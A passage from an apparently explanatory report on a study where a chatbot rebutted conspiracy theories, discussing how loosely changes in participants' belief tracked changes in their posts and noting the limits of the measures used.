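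Changes in belief and changes in posts were only loosely correlated (0.34 and 0.41), with one accounting for about 12% to 17% of the variation in the other. Rebuttals also made people less willing, on average, to spread a theory even when their belief in it had not fallen. Some of these people may have changed their minds in ways the belief slider did not detect. Others may have realised that they could not defend the theory in public, in which case they would soften or delete a claim after an objection while believing it as much as before.

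A writer may also come to doubt a claim but leave the text alone. We can't tell from the posts how common this is, because the measure combines what people wrote with how willing they were to share it. Someone who kept the same opinion but no longer wanted to post it would count as having changed. Participants also wrote the second post from scratch instead of editing the first, and the researchers did not measure how much of the chatbot's argument it contained.
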